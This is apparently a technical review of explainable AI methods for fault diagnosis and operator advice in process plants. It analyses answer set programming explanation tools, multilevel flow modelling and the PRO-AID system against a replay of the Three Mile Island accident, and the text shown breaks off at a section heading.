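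Hanna and colleagues chose to show every graph. They considered showing only the graphs that matched operators' stated preferences, and noted that this would be easy to program. They decided against it because, by their account, nobody in the accident thought of a stuck relief valve, and people tend to favor components that seem more important than a valve. A filter based on such preferences might have hidden the correct explanation.

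This is a good reason to show every conclusion, but a weaker reason to show every graph of each one. "The relief valve is stuck open" is a separate atom, so the system would report it no matter how many graphs it drew for a tripped pump or a closed feedwater valve. Filtering graphs would hide the stuck valve only if it appeared as a supporting step in some graphs of another conclusion and not in others.

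Operators already have too much to read, and each extra diagram adds to it. At second 118, the system was recommending at least five actions, each with one or more graphs. A second diagram that differed from the first by one pump would not have helped the operators much.

Extra graphs can also make a conclusion look better supported than it is. Both graphs for the feedwater valve contain the same mistaken inference from a shortage of water to a closed valve, but an operator could easily take them for independent confirmations.

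Hanna and colleagues suggest that a later version could let users decide whether to apply preferences, and could select a smaller set of explanations. Showing one graph first and the others on request would keep the alternatives available without making everyone read them.

### Computing time and missing links

The replay took 30 minutes of computing to cover 142 minutes of plant time, or roughly a fifth of a second for each second of readings. The diagnosis and explanation modules ran as separate processes. The diagnosis module sent explanation requests, which waited in a queue until the explanation module could process them.

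Hanna and colleagues report that the first batch of graphs took at most 5 seconds, and conclude that explanation would not slow the system down. They do not say how long it took to compute all the graphs. If the diagnosis module requested explanations every second and each request took the full 5 seconds, requests would pile up indefinitely. Their conclusion therefore depends on most requests being much faster, or on the system explaining only what has changed. Explaining only changes would make sense in a real control room anyway, because operators don't need a new explanation every second for the same closed valve.

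A more serious limitation is that the graphs can be incomplete. Besides simplifying facts, clingo deletes atoms that no rule or fact could make true, along with any condition that requires their absence. The answer sets stay the same, but the explanation module works from the simplified program, so some links might be missing, as Hanna and colleagues acknowledge. Trieu confirms in *Research Summary* (2025) that exp(ASP) and its immediate successor had this problem.

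An operator might well ask about some of the deleted atoms. For example, if the model had no rule about stuck valves, the atom "valve stuck" could never be true, so the system would have no graph to show that the rule was missing.

The explanation for the advice to open a feedwater valve could also omit the condition that nobody has attempted to open the valve. If the log contains no attempt at a given second, clingo can delete that condition, and the graph would then show the advice as depending only on the valve being closed.

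A complete graph would have been useful to the system's builders here, because the printed rule appears to contain a mistake. The rule is satisfied if nobody tried to open the valve during *any one* second in the permitted range, but it was presumably meant to require this of *every* second. An attempt one second ago would not stop the advice, because the range would still include seconds without an attempt. A graph showing "no attempt at second 1,150" as the reason for the advice might have prompted someone to ask about the other seconds.

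### Fewer assumptions and no circles

Later systems dealt with several of these problems. *exp(ASPc)* (2021) extended exp(ASP) to two common kinds of statement. A *choice rule*, such as "the valve is either open or closed", lets the solver choose among atoms. A *constraint*, such as "the valve is not closed while coolant is escaping through it", rules out combinations. The next system, xASP, no longer uses clingo's simplified program. According to Trieu, it generates only the rule instances needed for a particular question and does not simplify them first.

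*Explanations for Answer Set Programming* (Alviano, Trieu and colleagues, 2023) then introduced xASP2, which makes as few assumptions as possible. Assuming that every absent atom is false would be enough to explain any answer set, but would explain none of the absences. xASP2 first identifies the atoms that could never gain support, such as two atoms whose only rules require each other. It then looks for the smallest set of further atoms that it must assume false for the rest of the answer set to follow. Where possible, it leaves the atom that the user asked about out of this set, because assuming that an atom is absent does not explain why it is. Alviano and colleagues proved that a minimal set of assumptions always exists.

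The system then explains the atoms in order, using only atoms it has already explained, so its graphs contain no cycles, even among absent atoms. For the pair of atoms that require each other, the original definition could give a graph in which each atom's absence explains the other's. xASP2 instead reports that neither atom could ever gain support.

*The XAI system for answer set programming xASP2*, a fuller account by Alviano, Trieu and colleagues, describes a commercial program that prompted the work. The program had 420 rules and 651 facts, and its developers had spent the equivalent of about three weeks of full-time work tracing unexpected interactions between its modules. The developers expected one answer set and got two. xASP2 explained an atom that should not have been there. Alviano and colleagues also tested xASP2 on Latin squares, number puzzles in which no number may repeat in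 a row or column.

| Test | Average time | Links in the graph | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected atom in the commercial program | 14.85 seconds | 87 | 1 |
| Latin square, 4 by 4 (16 questions) | about 1.38 seconds | about 77 on average | 1 |
| Latin square, 9 by 9 (81 questions) | about 38 seconds | about 527 on average | 2 |

The commercial and Latin square tests ran on different computers, so their times are not directly comparable. Ten other randomly chosen atoms in the commercial program had almost the same average time, 14.79 seconds, with very little variation. This suggests that most of the time goes into processing the program, whatever the question.

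The graph gave the developers of the commercial program much less to look through, since it involved only 30 of the 420 rules, 11 of the 651 facts, and one assumption. But an operator in an emergency could not work through 87 links, let alone 527. The tests measured computing time and graph size, not whether anyone understood the graphs. A 15-second wait would be acceptable for a fault that lasts two hours, but less so for one that requires action within the first minute.

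xASP2 also has a weakness that matters for diagnosis. It explains an atom that is present only by a rule that could have produced it, and it counts a choice rule as sufficient. Suppose a model contains the choice "the relief valve is either open or closed", and a constraint rules out "closed" because the pressure is falling. If the operator asks why the valve is open, xASP2 can answer that the choice rule allows it. The falling pressure, which settled the matter, would not appear.

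Alviano and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations can be oversimplified. They show how to rewrite a program by hand so that the graph includes the deciding constraint, but leave automating this to future work. Until then, anyone modelling a plant for xASP2 would do better to write "if the pressure keeps falling, the valve is open" as an ordinary rule wherever possible.

### What current tools can answer

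*An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) surveys the available methods according to the questions users ask. The middle column of the table below gives a control-room version of each question.

| Question | In a control room | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this atom in this answer set, or absent from it? | Why does the system report steam in loop A? | Several tools, including xASP2 |
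| Why this atom and not that one? | Why an open valve and not ordinary cooling? | One dedicated method |
| Why is this answer set the best? | Why does the system rank this fault first? | No dedicated method |
| Why is this atom in some answer set, or not? | Why is a stuck valve a possibility? | Two dedicated methods |
| Why is this atom in every answer set, or in none? | Why has the system ruled out a stuck valve? | Formal proof systems |
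| Why is there no answer set? | Why do the readings fit no account of the plant? | Debugging tools and proof systems |
| Why is this atom in these particular answer sets? | Why do these three diagnoses all include a leak? | None |
| Why are there so many answer sets, or so few? | Why are there still nine possible faults? | None |

A method for answering one question can often answer another. For example, to explain why an answer set contains "steam in loop A", one can keep the rest of the set fixed, add a constraint that forbids steam there, and ask why the program no longer has an answer set. Eiter and colleagues therefore suggest that better explanations of contradictions could improve the answers to most of the other questions.

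The tools also differ in which parts of the ASP language they support. xASP2 handles choice rules and *aggregates*, which count or add things up. A plant model would need an aggregate for a rule such as "believe the alarm if at least two of the three sensors agree". xASP2 does not support *weak constraints*, which penalise undesirable answer sets so that the solver can find the one with the lowest total penalty. A modeller could use these to rank an ordinary fault above a far-fetched one. Of the eight tools that Eiter and colleagues compare, including xclingo and s(CASP), only DWASP, a debugging tool, accepts weak constraints. A system that ranked its diagnoses this way would therefore have no ready-made tool to explain the ranking.

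An off-line justification also requires an answer set to explain. If a faulty sensor sends a reading that violates a strict constraint in the model, the program may have no answer set, just when the operator most needs to know what is wrong. Debugging tools can then find a small group of rules that cannot all hold together. But these tools were made for programmers, and Eiter and colleagues write that it is unclear how to present such a group of rules to someone who is not an ASP expert.

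## Separating the cause of an event from the evidence for it

At second 1,201 of the Three Mile Island replay, the system advised the operators to open the auxiliary feedwater block valve on loop A. Put into words, its explanation graph reads: the valve is closed because the loop is short of water, and the loop is short of water because a pump tripped and the steam generator holds 20 centimetres of water, below the minimum of 30.

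A plant engineer would reverse the first half, since a closed valve keeps water out of the steam generator and makes the level fall, but a shortage of water does not close valves. The "because" in the graph introduces *evidence*, a reason to believe that the valve is closed. An operator who asks why a valve is closed usually wants the *cause*, which might be that a maintenance crew forgot to reopen it.

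### Traces that run backwards or stop early

The graph mixes causes with evidence, and it would be easier to read if it contained only evidence. Hanna and colleagues draw all of the following steps with the same solid line.

| Step in the trace | Relation in the plant |
|---|---|
| A pump tripped, so the loop is short of water | The trip causes the shortage |
| The steam generator level is below its minimum, so the loop is short of water | The low level is a symptom of the shortage |
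| The loop is short of water, so the valve is closed | A closed valve would cause the shortage |
| The valve is closed, so the operator should open it | The closed valve is a reason to act |

Sensors mostly register the effects of a fault, so a diagnostic system has to infer the unmeasured fault from them. The rules that contribute most to a diagnosis are therefore the most likely to mislead a reader who assumes they go from cause to effect.

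The graph for steam at second 901 has the right direction, since low pressure makes hot water boil, but it ends at a pressure reading of 1,213 psi. The pressure was low because coolant was escaping through the stuck relief valve. The system's output for second 847 lists both the steam and the stuck valve, but the rule for steam uses only temperature and pressure, so no path connects the two conclusions. An operator who asked about the steam would have learned that the pressure was low, but would still have had to work out that closing the block valve would help.

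In this model, the chains in an explanation graph mostly end at sensor readings. A causal account should end at a fault.

### Adding causes to a rule-based model

Adding rules in the physical direction, such as "if the valve is closed, the loop is short of water", is not enough to fix this in ASP. The system infers from the shortage that the valve is closed, so a graph that explained the shortage by the valve would make the shortage support itself. The explanation module discards such circular graphs, so it would keep the one with the tripped pump and the low level.

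One solution is to store the causal links as separate facts and leave the diagnostic rules alone:

```
causes(relief_valve_open, pressure_low).
causes(pressure_low, steam).
causes(feed_valve_closed, water_short).
because(E,C) :- causes(C,E), holds(E), holds(C).
```

`holds` marks anything the system has concluded with its ordinary rules. If the system has concluded that the relief valve is open, that the pressure is low and that there is steam, the last rule links the steam to the low pressure and the low pressure to the open valve. The explanation module can then take the evidence from the explanation graph and the cause from the `because` links.

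The modeller would also have to add faults at which a chain can end, and times, since a cause cannot come after its effect. Competing causes are harder to handle. At second 11, the reactor trip and the open relief valve were both lowering the pressure. If the modeller added a link for each, the module would list both, but the operator would not learn which one kept the pressure falling.

An answer that names a cause can also be false. The system concluded that the feedwater valve was closed, but it was already open at second 1,201. With the links above, the module would give the closed valve as the cause of the shortage. This answer sounds more convincing than the original trace but is just as wrong, because the only evidence that the valve was closed is the shortage itself. An operator could notice this only by seeing the evidence and the cause side by side.

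### Multilevel flow modelling

Writing causal links one at a time is slow and can easily leave gaps. *Multilevel flow modelling* derives the links from a description of what each part of the plant is for. In *Multilevel Flow Modelling of Process Plant for Diagnosis and Control*, Lind (1982) objected that control rooms gave operators readings from individual sensors when operators needed to know which plant functions were working. Lind cited Three Mile Island as a case where this mattered.

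A flow model represents a plant as flows of mass and energy through a few kinds of function. A *source* supplies material or energy, a *transport* moves it, a *storage* accumulates it, a *barrier* blocks it and a *sink* receives it. These functions do not correspond one-to-one with components, because a component can serve several functions and a function can depend on several components.

The levels record how one function serves another. In one of Lind's examples, a detailed level shows a reactor's cooling circuit as a pump that moves water between the reactor and a steam generator. A higher level shows the whole circuit as a single function that transports heat, which requires the water to flow. This explicitly links the goal of removing heat to the pump that makes it possible.

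Zhang, Lind and Ravn (2013), in *Consequence Reasoning in Multilevel Flow Modelling*, give rules for following a disturbance through such a model. Each function has a state, such as "low flow" for a transport or "high volume" for a storage, and each rule leads from a cause to a possible consequence. Suppose that a partly closed valve reduces the feedwater reaching a steam generator. In a small model of the steam generator and the heat it removes, the rules give this chain:

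| Cause | Consequence | Physical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feedwater transport: low flow | Water in the steam generator: low volume | Less water arrives |
| Water in the steam generator: low volume | Steam transport: low flow | There is less water to boil |
| Steam transport: low flow | Heat transport out of the primary loop: low flow | Steam carries the heat away |
| Heat transport out of the primary loop: low flow | Heat in the primary loop: high volume | Less heat leaves |

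The third row crosses from the flow of water to the flow of energy, using the link between levels.

These rules cannot be reversed to infer causes from effects. Low flow into the steam generator leads to a low volume there. But where the volume can influence the incoming flow, a low volume leads to a *high* flow because it draws in more water. To diagnose a low volume, a program has to look for states that would have produced it, which here are too little water coming in or too much steam going out.

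These rules don't cover the fully closed valves at Three Mile Island. A line with a closed valve can no longer transport water, so it becomes a kind of barrier, and Zhang and colleagues left barriers and automatic controls for separate treatment. Their program does record the justification, the rule and the assumptions behind each conclusion, which are what an explanation module needs.

### A test on a water treatment plant

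Oil and gas wells also bring up water, known as produced water, which has to be separated and cleaned. In *On-line Fault Diagnosis of Produced Water Treatment with Multilevel Flow Modeling*, Nielsen, Jespersen and colleagues (2018) tested a flow model on a pilot plant for this process in Denmark. They ran the plant with water and air but no oil.

At second 900, a bypass valve was opened by 10 percent, and water began to flow from the separator, a pressurised tank, back to the supply tank. The water level in the separator fell until the plant shut down automatically at second 1,198.

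The alarms did not show where the water was going, and several of them came from automatic controls reacting to the leak. One controller closed the normal water outlet as the water level fell, and another closed the air outlet as the pressure fell. The first alarm, at second 902, was for low air flow, and the alarm for a low water level came 161 seconds later.

The program treated each alarm as the state of a function and searched the model for possible causes.

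| Seconds | Active alarms | Causes inferred | Open bypass valve among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 908–943 | 6 | 16 | Yes |
| 944–1,062 | 6 | 14 | Yes |
| 1,063–1,198 | 7 | 15 | Yes |

The true cause was therefore on the list almost five minutes before the shutdown. But the list was more than twice as long as the list of alarms, and the method could not rank its entries. An operator would have had to check about 15 possibilities while the level was falling.

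To see how the list might be shortened, Nielsen and colleagues had a process expert compare all 18 causes that appeared during the test with the eight alarms. Three causes fitted every alarm: the open bypass valve, a failed level controller, and too much water leaving the separator. The controller had probably not failed, because it had closed its outlet valve as it should. The excess outflow was the leak through the bypass valve, described without a location.

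The expert could narrow the list this far by considering how strongly each cause would affect the plant. The flow model records only whether one function can influence another, so it keeps causes too weak to set off an alarm. Two of the 18 causes would not have triggered any of the eight alarms. A smaller model would produce a shorter list but cover fewer faults. The test was also favourable, because it used a single fault in a valve that the model already represented.

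### Physical balances in PRO-AID

PRO-AID, a diagnostic program from Argonne National Laboratory, can take quantities into account because it uses equations that describe how a fault-free plant conserves mass, energy and momentum. A *residual* is the difference between the two sides of an equation when the program fills in the sensor readings. If this difference is larger than measurement noise and modelling errors can explain, the residual is active, and a sensor or component that the equation covers must be faulty.

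For example, three flow meters along a single pipe should all give the same reading. Subtracting the readings in pairs gives three residuals, and each fault moves a particular set of them away from zero, called its *fault signature*.

| Fault | Meter 1 minus meter 2 | Meter 2 minus meter 3 | Meter 1 minus meter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter 1 reads wrongly | Active | Zero | Active |
| Meter 2 reads wrongly | Active | Active | Zero |
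| Meter 3 reads wrongly | Zero | Active | Active |
| Leak between meters 1 and 2 | Active | Zero | Active |

Each row lists a cause and its effects. A program diagnoses a fault by finding the row that matches the active residuals. It can then explain the diagnosis by reasoning from the cause to its effects. For example, if meter 2 were wrong, the first two residuals would be active and the third would be zero, which matches the residuals from the plant. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) says that operators naturally check a diagnosis this way.

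The first and last rows are identical, so these residuals cannot distinguish a bad meter from a leak. Telling them apart would take another measurement. Where a plant lacks a sensor, PRO-AID can sometimes calculate the missing value from its equations and use it as a *virtual sensor*, but that value is only as reliable as the sensors and components it depends on.

Dave and colleagues tried the program on a loop at Argonne that purifies liquid sodium. A heat exchanger cools the sodium on its way to a filter, and a thermocouple (an electrical thermometer) labelled TC 117 measures the temperature at the exchanger's hot-side outlet. About 500 seconds into the run, the operators added 10 °C to the thermocouple's signal. Residuals 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 became active about a minute later, once the deviation was statistically significant. Only F6, a fault in TC 117, had this signature.

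A rule-based system would have accepted the same temperature reading as fact. PRO-AID could identify it as wrong because readings from other sensors around the heat exchanger limited what the temperature could be.

### An answer about the other faults

PRO-AID's results went to a question-answering agent built on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. A separate program gave the agent recent sensor data and the connections between residuals, faults, components and sensors. Dave and colleagues asked the agent to explain why the other faults had been "exonerated".

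The agent answered that each fault has its own signature, and that the other faults would have triggered a different set of residuals. This is correct but only restates the method. The agent did not give the residuals that any other fault would have triggered, so an operator could not check the claim. It also left F5 out of its list of ruled-out faults.

The agent's earlier output contained much of what a better answer needed. It listed the sensors behind each active residual:

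| Sensor | Active residuals that use it directly |
|---|---|
| Thermocouple TC 117 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| Flow meter FT 103 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| Thermocouple TC 114 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| Thermocouple TC 119 | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| Thermocouple TC 116 | 1, 2, 3, 5 |

Residual 3 uses a virtual sensor in place of TC 114. If TC 114 had been the faulty sensor, residual 3 should have stayed at zero, but it was active. The same reasoning is evidence against TC 119 or TC 116 being the faulty sensor.

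The flow meter feeds the same five residuals as TC 117, so to rule it out, an operator would need to see a residual that stayed at zero but that a bad flow meter would have activated. Residual 4 is probably the one, but the answer does not mention it.

Another of the agent's answers had a similar weakness. When asked about TC 119, the agent noted that the sensor's readings were rising and becoming less consistent, then correctly concluded that it was working normally. Those reasons would have fit a faulty sensor just as well.

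The experiment involved one artificial fault in one sensor. Argonne reports that PRO-AID has also diagnosed problems using data from light-water reactors, the type at Three Mile Island, and that it ranks possible faults by probability. Even when correct, a diagnosis such as "TC 117 is faulty" explains the residuals but not whether the sensor has drifted, come loose or been miscalibrated.

### Why this rather than that

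The question about the other faults was a series of contrasts, such as "why TC 117 rather than FT 103?" In their 2026 survey, Eiter and colleagues cite the computer scientist Tim Miller's argument that all why-questions should be treated as contrasts. An operator who asks why the steam generator level is low usually wants to know what made it low rather than normal.

Eiter, Geibinger and Oetsch (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations for Answer-Set Programs*, worked out how to answer such questions in ASP. The method looks for a slightly altered program in which the expected result occurs instead of the actual one, then compares the reasons for each. The following program shows how it works:

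```
level_low    :- pump_running, valve_closed.
level_normal :- pump_running, valve_open.
pump_running.
valve_closed.
```

Its only answer set contains `pump_running`, `valve_closed` and `level_low`. The operator asks why the level is low rather than normal. Before the method can answer, someone has to specify which rules and facts must stay as they are, here the first three lines, and which new facts it may assume, here `valve_open`. Mallinger (2025), in *Towards Implementing Contrastive Explanations for Answer-Set Programs*, sets out the definitions, which give these steps:

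1. Find an altered program that has an answer set with the expected result and without the actual one. It must keep all the fixed lines and as many of the others as possible. Here this means deleting `valve_closed` and assuming `valve_open`.
2. Find a smallest set of lines that produces the actual result in the original program: the first rule, `pump_running` and `valve_closed`.
3. Find a smallest set that produces the expected result in the altered program: the second rule, `pump_running` and `valve_open`.
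4. Remove everything that the two sets share and everything that was fixed. This leaves `valve_closed` on one side and `valve_open` on the other.
5. Report both remainders, together with any non-fixed lines deleted in step 1.

The level is low because the valve is closed, and it would be normal if the valve were open. The answer leaves out the pump because it is running in both cases. The definitions also exclude answers that assume the expected result, such as the useless answer that the level would be normal if it were normal.

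This answer names a cause only because the rules run from causes to effects. In Hanna and colleagues' model, the rule runs the other way, from the shortage to the closed valve. If an operator asked that system why the valve was closed rather than open, the same method could only give the shortage, which is evidence that the valve is closed, not the cause of its closing. Contrast makes an explanation shorter but doesn't ensure that it names a cause.

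The choice of fixed lines also matters. If the first rule were not fixed, the method could keep the valve closed, assume that it was also open, and delete the rule that a closed valve lowers the level. The level would be normal in this altered program, but the answer would be physically absurd. A modeller can prevent this by fixing the physical rules and adding a constraint that no valve is both open and closed.

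Mallinger built a tool that lets the user enter the actual and expected results and mark the fixed lines. The tool took about 3.5 seconds to produce one explanation for a standard 9-by-9 Sudoku, and about five minutes for a 25-by-25 one with 500,000 rule instances. These times exclude *grounding*, the step that replaces placeholders with actual values.

For a plant model, grounding would be the bigger obstacle. Clingo simplifies the program during grounding, but the tool cannot, because the expected result may depend on rules that are irrelevant to the actual result. It therefore replaces every placeholder with every constant in the program. Hanna and colleagues' rule for steam has four placeholders, so with only 100 constants it would turn into 100 million instances. One minute of the replay already has 60 different times, and temperatures and pressures would add more constants.

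Small programs can also produce too many explanations for a single question. In one of Mallinger's examples, the user asks why a point in a three-point diagram is blue rather than green, and the tool returns six.

*Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) defines similar comparisons for propositional logic, which has no placeholders, and uses ASP to implement them for one standard form of formula. The method computes "causes" for both the actual and the expected result. As in ASP, these are physical causes only if the formulas describe how the plant behaves.

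### What each design needs and what it misses

The designs require different kinds of work from the people who build them.

| Design | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Causal links added to rules | Every link, with times and possible faults | Gaps wherever nobody wrote a link |
| Multilevel flow modelling | The plant's functions, flows and goals | Long lists of causes with no ranking |
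| PRO-AID | A plant diagram, component equations and enough sensors | Different faults with the same signature |
| Contrastive explanation in ASP | Causal rules, an expected result and a choice of what may change | Large programs, and absurd answers if too little is fixed |

Argonne says that a user only has to give PRO-AID a diagram of the plant's pipes and instruments, because the program assembles its model from a library of standard components. That would save much of the work of writing rules. However, Dave and colleagues note that the component models' parameters must be fitted to plant data, and that each model needs a minimum set of sensors. At Three Mile Island, the quality of a diagnosis would have depended on how well the equations could make up for the missing readings of the relief valve's position and the water level in the core.

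None of the designs can name a fault that is missing from its model. In that case, a system that uses causal links either gives no cause or gives a wrong one that is in the model. A flow model may still lead operators to the right area, because it includes general functions as well as specific components. If Nielsen and colleagues had left the bypass valve out of their model, "too much water leaving the separator" would still have fitted every alarm, and an operator could have started looking there.

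PRO-AID can detect a fault it has no name for, because any fault that upsets a balance activates a residual. But an unlisted fault may have the same signature as a listed one. If the table for the three flow meters had no row for leaks, a leak between meters 1 and 2 would exactly match "meter 1 reads wrongly". The forward check would also succeed, and a technician might replace a working meter while the pipe kept leaking.

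Mallinger's tool shows the user an error message if the expected result does not appear anywhere in the program. An operator who asked "why ordinary cooling rather than a stuck relief valve?" would then learn that the model had no rule about stuck relief valves, so the absence of that diagnosis was not evidence against one.

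## Answering "what should be done?"

An operator who has learned that the relief valve is stuck open still has to decide what to do about it. A full recommendation has six parts:

1. the action
2. the condition that calls for it
3. whether the operator can carry it out now
4. the goal it serves
5. the effects to expect
6. the risks

For the stuck valve at Three Mile Island, the answer might read: "Close the block valve, because the relief valve appears to be stuck open. The block valve is open and responds to its switch. Closing it should stop the loss of coolant, and the pressure should stop falling. The relief valve cannot release excess pressure until you reopen the block valve."

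Operators need the later parts most when something goes wrong. If the pressure keeps falling after they close the block valve, the expected effect has not appeared, so the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete. If the block valve jams, knowing the goal lets them look for another way to reach it, such as pumping in water faster than it escapes.

### What the feedwater rule contains

Hanna and colleagues' rule for the auxiliary feedwater block valves recommends opening a valve if it is closed and nobody has tried to open it.

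| Part of a full recommendation | In the rule? |
|---|---|
| Action | Yes, open the valve |
| Condition | Yes, the valve is closed |
| Whether the operator can do it | In part. The rule looks for earlier attempts, but not at whether the valve has power |
| Goal | No |
| Expected effects | No |
| Risks | No |

The explanation graph for this advice mentions a shortage of water only as evidence that the valve is closed. An operator who knows the plant will guess that the goal is to end the shortage. Hanna and colleagues give a different reason in their text, that these valves should normally be open, but the rule includes neither reason.

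They call the conditions in their seven action rules criteria for *executing* an action. These criteria cover whether an action is possible, but not whether it is a good idea. For example, operators can change the reactor's power at any time, but that isn't a reason to do it. The feedwater rule works without this distinction because an operator can open a closed valve on this line, and the closed valve is also a sign that something is wrong.

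### Advice ahead of the operators

The system recommended the right actions long before the operators took them.

| Action | First listed advice | In the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Open the auxiliary feedwater block valves | Second 2 | Operators opened them at seconds 499 and 500 |
| Close the relief valve's block valve | Second 16 | Operators closed it at second 8,521 |
| Turn on high-pressure injection | Second 118 | It started automatically at second 122 |

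The system was more than eight minutes ahead on the feedwater valves and more than two hours and 20 minutes ahead on the block valve. Hanna and colleagues conclude that it would have helped the operators.

This result comes from one accident, and the modellers worked from reports that had already identified these valves. They did not run the system on ordinary reactor trips, so nobody knows how often it would recommend closing the block valve when the relief valve was working properly. The advice about the feedwater valves at second 2 was right partly by luck, since the system would have inferred that they were closed even if they had been open.

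The published output also leaves out the minutes after second 279, when the operators made their most damaging mistake by throttling the high-pressure injection. Hanna and colleagues print recommendations for only a few moments. Those for seconds 118 and 8,521 include advice to turn the injection on, but the only advice printed for the two hours in between is about a feedwater valve, at second 1,201. A reader cannot tell whether the system would have advised against cutting the flow when the operators did so.

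At second 118, the system listed its recommendations in no particular order, and one of them was to close the relief valve, which it had already diagnosed as stuck open.

### An error in "not attempted"

With shorter names, the feedwater rule is:

```
recommend(open,V,T) :- feed_valve(V), time(T), closed(V,T),
    not attempted(open,V,T1), time(T1), T <= T1+M, period(M).
```

`V` is the valve, `T` is the time of the advice, and `M` is how many seconds back the rule should look for an earlier attempt. The rule is satisfied if even one second `T1` in that period has no attempt, so a recent attempt does not stop the advice.

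Suppose `M` is 10. The operators try to open the valve on loop A at second 499, and at second 505 the system still infers that the valve is closed.

| Value of `T1` | Attempt in the log? | Is `not attempted` true? |
|---|---|---|
| 495 to 498 | No | Yes |
| 499 | Yes | No |
| 500 to 505 | No | Yes |

Ten of the eleven seconds satisfy the condition, so the system repeats the advice six seconds after the operators acted on it. To stop the advice, they would have to try the valve in all eleven seconds. The rule requires ∃T1 ¬attempted(T1), "there is a second without an attempt", but it should require ¬∃T1 attempted(T1), "there is no second with an attempt".

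The usual repair in ASP is to define the recent attempt first and then negate it:

```
tried_recently(V,T) :- attempted(open,V,T1), time(T),
    T1 <= T, T <= T1+M, period(M).
recommend(open,V,T) :- feed_valve(V), closed(V,T),
    not tried_recently(V,T).
```

Now the attempt at second 499 blocks the advice from second 499 to 509. The explanation also improves, because the operator reads that nobody has tried the valve recently rather than that nobody tried it at second 495.

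The repair does not remove the later mistakes. The system gave the advice again at second 1,201, although Hanna and colleagues claim that it stopped after second 499. Under the printed rule, the system must also have given the advice at second 847, when it still considered both valves closed. By second 1,201 the attempt was 702 seconds old, well outside the system's 60-second window, so the repaired rule would have given the advice too.

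Remembering attempts for longer would hide this symptom, but it would also suppress correct advice about a valve that had failed to open. Reading the valve's position from the control panel would be better. If the valve is still closed after an attempt to open it, the system should recommend something else, such as sending someone to look at it.

### Stored recommendations and written procedures

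The simplest way to produce better advice is to have experts write it beforehand. An article in the trade publication NS Energy describes SERO, an expert system at the Genelba gas-fired power plant in Argentina. When a turbine trips, SERO's rules determine the root cause and select a recommendation. Each possible cause and recommendation has a number, which another program uses to look up a text and a sound file. The operator hears the announcement without looking at a screen.

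Every announcement begins with a word that names its type, such as "inference" for a root cause or "recommendation" for advice. The developers left out a replay button because an operator might mistake an old message for a new one. They report good results but give no measurements.

Experts can write such messages calmly and include the goal and the risks without extra computation. However, the message is the same whatever else has failed in the plant.

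Written emergency procedures have the same strength and weakness. Song and Gofuku (2018), in *Planning of alternative countermeasures for a station blackout*, distinguish three ways to plan a response. Operators can follow an emergency procedure step by step, use the looser guidelines for severe accidents and set priorities themselves, or, if neither fits, work out a response from their knowledge of the plant. The paper cites Three Mile Island and the 2011 Fukushima accident as cases that went beyond the prepared responses.

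### Deriving effects and actions from a flow model

A program can follow the effects of an action through a multilevel flow model in the same way as it follows a disturbance, from one function to the next. Suryono and Gofuku (2018), in *Techniques to derive additional information of operation actions for computer-based operating procedure*, use this to add expected effects to the steps of a written procedure. Their method works as follows:

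1. Link each step of the procedure to a change in the model. Closing a valve, for instance, changes a transport function from "normal" to "no flow".
2. Follow the consequences through the model.
3. Look up which component performs each affected function and what flows through it.
4. Fill in a sentence pattern, which gives results such as "no flow of mechanical energy in turbine".
5. Keep the sentences about important components. If together they match a known plant condition, show its name instead.

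For an automatic reactor trip, the program lists six affected components, from the control rods to the electric grid, and sums up the result as "hot shutdown". For isolating a steam generator with a broken tube, it lists the turbine, the steam isolation valve, the reactor coolant pump and the condenser. No technical term matches the second case, so the operator would see all the sentences.

The model does not give the size or timing of the effects, which can mislead operators. It represents a trip as the end of heat production in the core, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after a trip, and this heat damaged the core at Three Mile Island. An operator who took "no flow of heat in reactor vessel" literally might think that cooling no longer mattered. Suryono and Gofuku left testing with operators to future work.

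A program can also search a flow model for candidate actions to counter a plant anomaly. An early version, described in a Japanese paper by Gofuku, Adachi and Tanaka (1998), infers what the anomaly will affect, ranks the goals that need restoring, and then looks for actions that would restore them. Gofuku, Inoue and Sugihara (2017), in *A technique to generate plausible counter-operation procedures for an emergency situation*, extended the approach to whole procedures and tried it on simulated losses of coolant in which some safety systems had also failed.

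Song and Gofuku applied it to a boiling water reactor that has lost electrical power. One goal is to carry heat away from the core by adding water, and the model lists the systems designed to do this. Most use electric pumps, so a search for working alternatives leads to the injection systems whose pumps run on the reactor's steam.

If these fail as well, the program looks for any other function that could influence the goal, even if nobody designed it for that purpose. At Fukushima, workers used the fire protection system to put water into a reactor. The program can suggest the same measure because its model includes the pipes that connect the fire protection system to the reactor's cooling system.

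Because the program starts from a goal, each action it finds is linked to that goal, and the path between them explains why the action should help. The model does not show whether the action would help enough. For example, a fire pump might be too weak to force water into a reactor at high pressure. A search may also return several procedures, and Gofuku and Song address how to choose among them in *A Systematic Selection of Counter Operation Procedures in an Unexpected Situation*.

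### Planning from preconditions and effects

Many goals take several actions in the right order. *A rule based approach for planning counter actions* handles this by working backwards from a goal to a tree of the plant states it requires and the actions that bring them about. A more general method describes each action by its preconditions and effects and lets a solver search for a sequence that reaches the goal. In ASP, the core of such a planner takes only a few lines:

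```
1 { do(A,T) : action(A) } 1 :- step(T).
:- do(A,T), needs(A,F), not holds(F,T).
holds(F,T+1) :- do(A,T), adds(A,F).
holds(F,T+1) :- holds(F,T), step(T), not removed(F,T).
removed(F,T) :- do(A,T), removes(A,F).
:- goal(F), last(T), not holds(F,T).
```

The first line chooses one action for each step. The second rules out any action whose preconditions do not hold. The next three compute the effects and leave everything else unchanged. The last line rejects plans that do not reach the goal.

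If closing the relief valve required that the valve not be stuck, the planner would discard that action and close the block valve instead. The replayed system had no such precondition and was still recommending both actions at second 8,521.

Hanna and colleagues left the planning module out of the replay. The module dates from 2019 and dealt with problems such as a turbine control valve that sticks shut.

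Explaining a planned action is harder than finding it. The action comes from a choice rule, which current tools such as xASP2 treat as a sufficient explanation. The graph for "close the block valve" would show only that the planner was free to choose it. The goal, which is the constraint in the last line, would not appear. One remedy is to remove the action from the plan, recompute the effects, and report which goal fails. The operator would then read that coolant will keep escaping unless the block valve is closed.

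### Trying the action in a simulation first

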